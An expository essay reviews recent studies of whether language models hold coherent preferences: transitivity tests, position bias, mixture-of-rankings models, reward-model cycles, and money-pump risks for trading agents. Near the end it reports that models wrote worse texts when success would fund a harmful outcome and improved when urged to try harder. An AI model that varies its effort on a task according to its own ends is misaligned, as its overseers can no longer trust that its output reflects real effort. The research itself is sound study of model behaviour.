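For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model may answer differently when the question is repeated or the options are swapped, they asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

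They then fitted a random utility model to the answers. In such a model, each option has a fixed score plus some noise that changes from one question to the next, and the option with the higher total wins. In the version they used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where μ is an option's average score, σ is the size of its noise, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If two options are one point apart and each has noise of size 1, the better one wins 76% of the time. Researchers find the scores that best fit some of the answers and then check them on pairs they held back. If the scores predict those answers too, a single ranking describes the model's choices well.

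As models got larger, the predictions became more accurate and cycles became rarer, falling below 1% of randomly chosen trios in the largest models. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of trios, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

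This is the best evidence so far that more capable systems become more coherent, but the test for cycles was easy. Three random events from such a varied list usually differ a lot in value, and even a noisy chooser rarely forms a cycle among such options.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues took larger models' more decisive answers as a sign of growing completeness. But a model that is only allowed to answer "A" or "B" has to pick one even if it can't rank them. Finding a gap requires improving one option slightly and checking whether the model then prefers it, as with the jobs in Lisbon and Oslo.

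### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did something similar with 100 of the same statements. They used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven rungs. For example, if the original statement is that a country protects a rare bird in half of its range, the country protects less of the range on the lower rungs and more on the higher ones. The researchers compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each. The share of comparisons that a rung wins against any given statement should never fall as we climb the ladder.

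In an average of 59.5% of cases, it never fell. The models picked the higher of two rungs 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which rungs were better. A model that fails the test may therefore choose the original over another statement, that statement over the improved version, and the improved version over the original.

The table gives the share of cases without a fall for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning here means that the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

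| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped in five of the six models. Size didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini in both columns.

A single small dip in a win rate counts as a failure on this test, although most of the win rates followed a fairly regular trend. A flat win rate counts as a success, so a model that chooses the bird over some trivial statement every time, at every rung, passes without having responded to the improvements at all. Opus 4.6's win rates were notably flat. With reasoning, they showed a statistically clear trend in only 58% of cases, so its high score is probably due in part to easy comparisons.

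Ajayi and colleagues interpret the failures as intransitive preferences, but I think some of them could be gaps like the job-seeker's. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where they averaged around 40%, and best on statements about life and species, where they scored 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. People, too, often find it hard to compare options involving religion or personal freedom. We can't tell from forced choices whether a model has a cycle or a gap. A model that traded this way could lose out in either case, because the recruiter's two swaps could work on it.

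### Labels, extra options and prices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. The table gives results for seven of the models on three tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

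| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Extra option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster took trios of portfolios in which the model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and counted how often it also preferred the first to the third. Random answers would score 0.5. All the models except Claude 4.5 Haiku scored above 0.95. For Haiku, about one in seven of these trios was a cycle. High scores are less surprising here than they would be for parrots and property rights, because a simple formula with two numbers can rank every portfolio.

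For the second test, they offered the same portfolio as both A and B. Scores ranged from 0 for a model that always chose the same letter to 1 for an unbiased model, which would choose each letter half the time. Most models scored close to 0. This bias does no harm when the options are identical, but it can decide a choice between options that are nearly equal. A seller who controls the layout could exploit it by always putting their offer in the favoured position. Buchanan and Foster removed the bias before checking for cycles by averaging over both layouts, so a model that sees each offer in only one layout may choose in cycles more often than the table suggests.

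The last test adds a third portfolio that is clearly worse than the other two. This shouldn't change the odds that the model picks one of the original two over the other. A score of 0.5 means that those odds change by a factor of three, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means a factor of about 15. The model often still favors the same portfolio after such a change, so its ranking is more stable than the strength of its preferences.

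All 12 models avoided risk, though not equally. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's choices by the utility function

V = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

with the return and the standard deviation in percentage points. A higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. Gemma 4, with a β of 0.004, gives them 4.5 and 7.8 and takes the riskier one. Ministral 3, with a β of 0.011, gives them 3.6 and 0.5 and takes the safer one. A firm that let both models trade for it might pay to swap one portfolio for the other and then pay again to swap back, much as Christensen and his wife lost money by betting separately.

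Stated prices can also be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's wishes to six models and asked them about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most this person would pay for a single item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. The answers are estimates of someone else's preferences, not the model's own, but a shopping assistant would act on them.

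Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay at most $300 for an early flight and $400 for a late one. When it compares the two directly, it says that the late flight is worth only $50 more. An assistant that trades on these numbers could make the following deals:

| Deal | Why the assistant accepts | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the early ticket for $301 | It is worth $300 | +$301 |
| Buy a late ticket for $399 | It is worth $400 | −$98 |
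| Swap the late ticket for an early one and $51 | The difference is worth $50 | −$47 |

The assistant is back to holding a ticket for the early flight and has lost $47. It always ranked the late flight above the early one, so the cycle is in its preferences over combinations of flights and money, not in its ranking of flights. A model can therefore pass every test of transitivity between items and still be vulnerable to a money pump.

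Ford and colleagues report large and persistent inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. They also compared a direct estimate of the difference between two offers with the sum of the differences along a chain of other offers, which is closer to a test for cycles. Both checks assume that an item's dollar value doesn't depend on how much money the person has left.

### One model as an electorate

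Researchers usually treat such inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a model may instead have several rankings, each coherent, that form cycles when combined, as the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo do. Models learn from text by millions of people who disagree, and then from the feedback of many annotators, so they could plausibly pick up more than one point of view.

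Seven models compared pairs of options in four tasks, each with 50 options. They had to say which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities has more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life (the time in which half of it decays). The people in the car task come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings.

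Chawla and colleagues first tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then

P(A ≻ C) ≥ the larger of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C)

Strong stochastic transitivity requires a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it falls short by 20 percentage points, even though its majority choices contain no cycle. Choices based on a single ranking meet this requirement if each option's score is subject to noise with the same distribution. The chance of choosing one option over another then depends only on the gap between their scores, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

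The test works as follows:

1. Give each option a Borda score, which here means the average share of comparisons that it wins. Put every trio in order of these scores and average the shortfall over all trios.
2. Find the best-fitting rule by which a larger gap in Borda scores never makes the higher option less likely to win. This rule stands in for a single noisy ranking.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the rule and count how often their shortfall is at least as large as the real one.

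In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was too large for the rule to explain. This was also true when Chawla and colleagues looked at each wording and order separately. The unexplained part ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas.

They conclude that no single ranking can explain the answers, however noisy it is. That goes a little too far, because the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used allows some options to have more noise than others. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, with noise of 0.3 for A and B but 2 for C. The formula then predicts that A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 69% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 88% of the time, so a single ranking can violate it by 19 points.

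A real cycle is harder to explain away, because under that formula a model chooses the higher-scoring option more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B produced one in the moral dilemmas. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

To allow for several rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model:

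P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × s(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the weight of ranking k, θᵢₖ is the score of option i in that ranking, and s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a gap between scores into a probability. The model answers each question as if it had drawn one ranking at random according to the weights. With probability αₖ, it ignores the scores in that ranking and picks one of the two options at random. If the rankings are those of Ana, Ben and Cleo, with equal weights and no noise, the model chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

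A model like this behaves like an electorate that picks one voter at random to answer each question. Developers can instead set a model to always give its most probable answer. This model would then give the majority's answer every time, and a seller could pump it just as he pumped the committee.

The idea of an electorate could also be wrong for a particular model. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce. The model might instead be weighing several qualities differently from one pair to the next, as Mr. S. did with rank and salary.

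The next table gives the estimated number of rankings, adjusted for their weights. Two equally weighted rankings count as 2, but a split of 90% to 10% counts as 1.4. An asterisk marks estimates for which the fitting procedure didn't converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
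| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases. The four estimates above 4 are uncertain, because the procedure allowed at most five rankings and, on artificial data, became less reliable when the true number was five. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 clearly violates strong stochastic transitivity, yet the mixture model finds only one ranking. Something other than a mix of rankings must therefore cause the violations, possibly uneven noise.

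Chawla and colleagues also tested how well the mixture model predicts choices between held-out pairs. It did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. It gained little or nothing on jokes and cities, although the table lists several rankings for many of the language models on those tasks, so I would trust those counts less.

Some of the rankings look like moral outlooks. People's answers in the Moral Machine experiment split into three groups. The largest, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the largest group's.

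Other rankings look more like confusion. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. A single ranking may also reflect a lack of information. Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models have only one ranking of half-lives because they contain too little information about the subject to produce conflicting ones.

They say that the rankings only describe a model's behaviour and needn't correspond to anything inside it. The same was true of Wentworth's pizza committee.

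### How training handles a cycle

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer x a score r(x). Suppose most annotators prefer answer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. No reward model can agree with the majority on all three pairs, because the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If there are finitely many answers, no ties and no Condorcet cycle, the majority's preferences form a ranking, and a reward model can represent them by scoring the answers in that order.

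If Ana, Ben and Cleo are the annotators, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the usual fitting method gives all three answers the same reward. This removes the cycle, along with the information that a majority prefers A to B.

A language model that compares two answers side by side can still learn cyclic preferences, because it can learn a separate response to each pair. If the majority's verdicts on all three pairs form a cycle and developers train the model to give those verdicts, it will learn the cycle exactly.

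A reward model can also contradict the majority even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A ≻ B ≻ C and two rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

If every pair comes up equally often, the usual method ranks answers by total wins, as the Borda count does, so B gets the highest reward. This ranking is coherent, but it doesn't match the majority's choice.

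Developers can also train a model towards a preference they choose. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a target level of risk aversion, and its choices between portfolios then closely matched that target. Such training makes a model more predictable in one kind of choice, but it doesn't show that the model's other preferences are coherent.

### From choosing to acting

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting various policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

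Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the text was chosen as the best, a sponsor would pay for an outcome. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two texts without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also made three comparisons that did not depend on the fitted utilities.

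| Comparison | Wins for the first version, without ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no measurable difference to the quality of the models' essays. They did no better than a standard prompt with a generally good cause, and letting the models reason before writing didn't help. An appeal for effort did improve the essays, so the models can't already have been doing their best.

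The models wrote worse texts when success would have paid for something harmful, so a promised outcome can affect their work. This counts against the objection that they didn't believe an essay would save anybody's life. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. That training may affect behaviour in a way that a ranking based on forced choices does not.

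Other behaviour may follow a model's preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. So measured preferences may be a fair guide to agents whose work consists of similar choices, such as recommending a charity or picking a portfolio, but they don't reliably predict how hard an agent will work on a task that takes days.

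An agent on a long task also has instructions to follow, remembers what it has done and has to predict the results of its actions. The studies of preferences mostly leave out these conditions. Buchanan and Foster, for example, started a new session for every question. Memory could make an agent more consistent, but it could also lead the agent to repeat an early mistake.

The most capable models in these tests, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer their developers' strongest. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models had more coherent preferences. That trend may have continued, but the results for the GPT-5.4 family are a reason not to assume it has.

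There is also little direct evidence on money pumps. Buchanan and Foster warn that a trading partner could use cycles in a model's choices to take money from its owner, but they tested for cycles by asking models separate questions, with no trading and nothing to lose. A direct test would give a model goods and a budget, find a cycle in its choices, and then offer it the swaps in that cycle one at a time for a fee. The test should be run both with and without a record of earlier trades. A model that pays only when it can't see the record has circular preferences but can use the record to avoid losing money.
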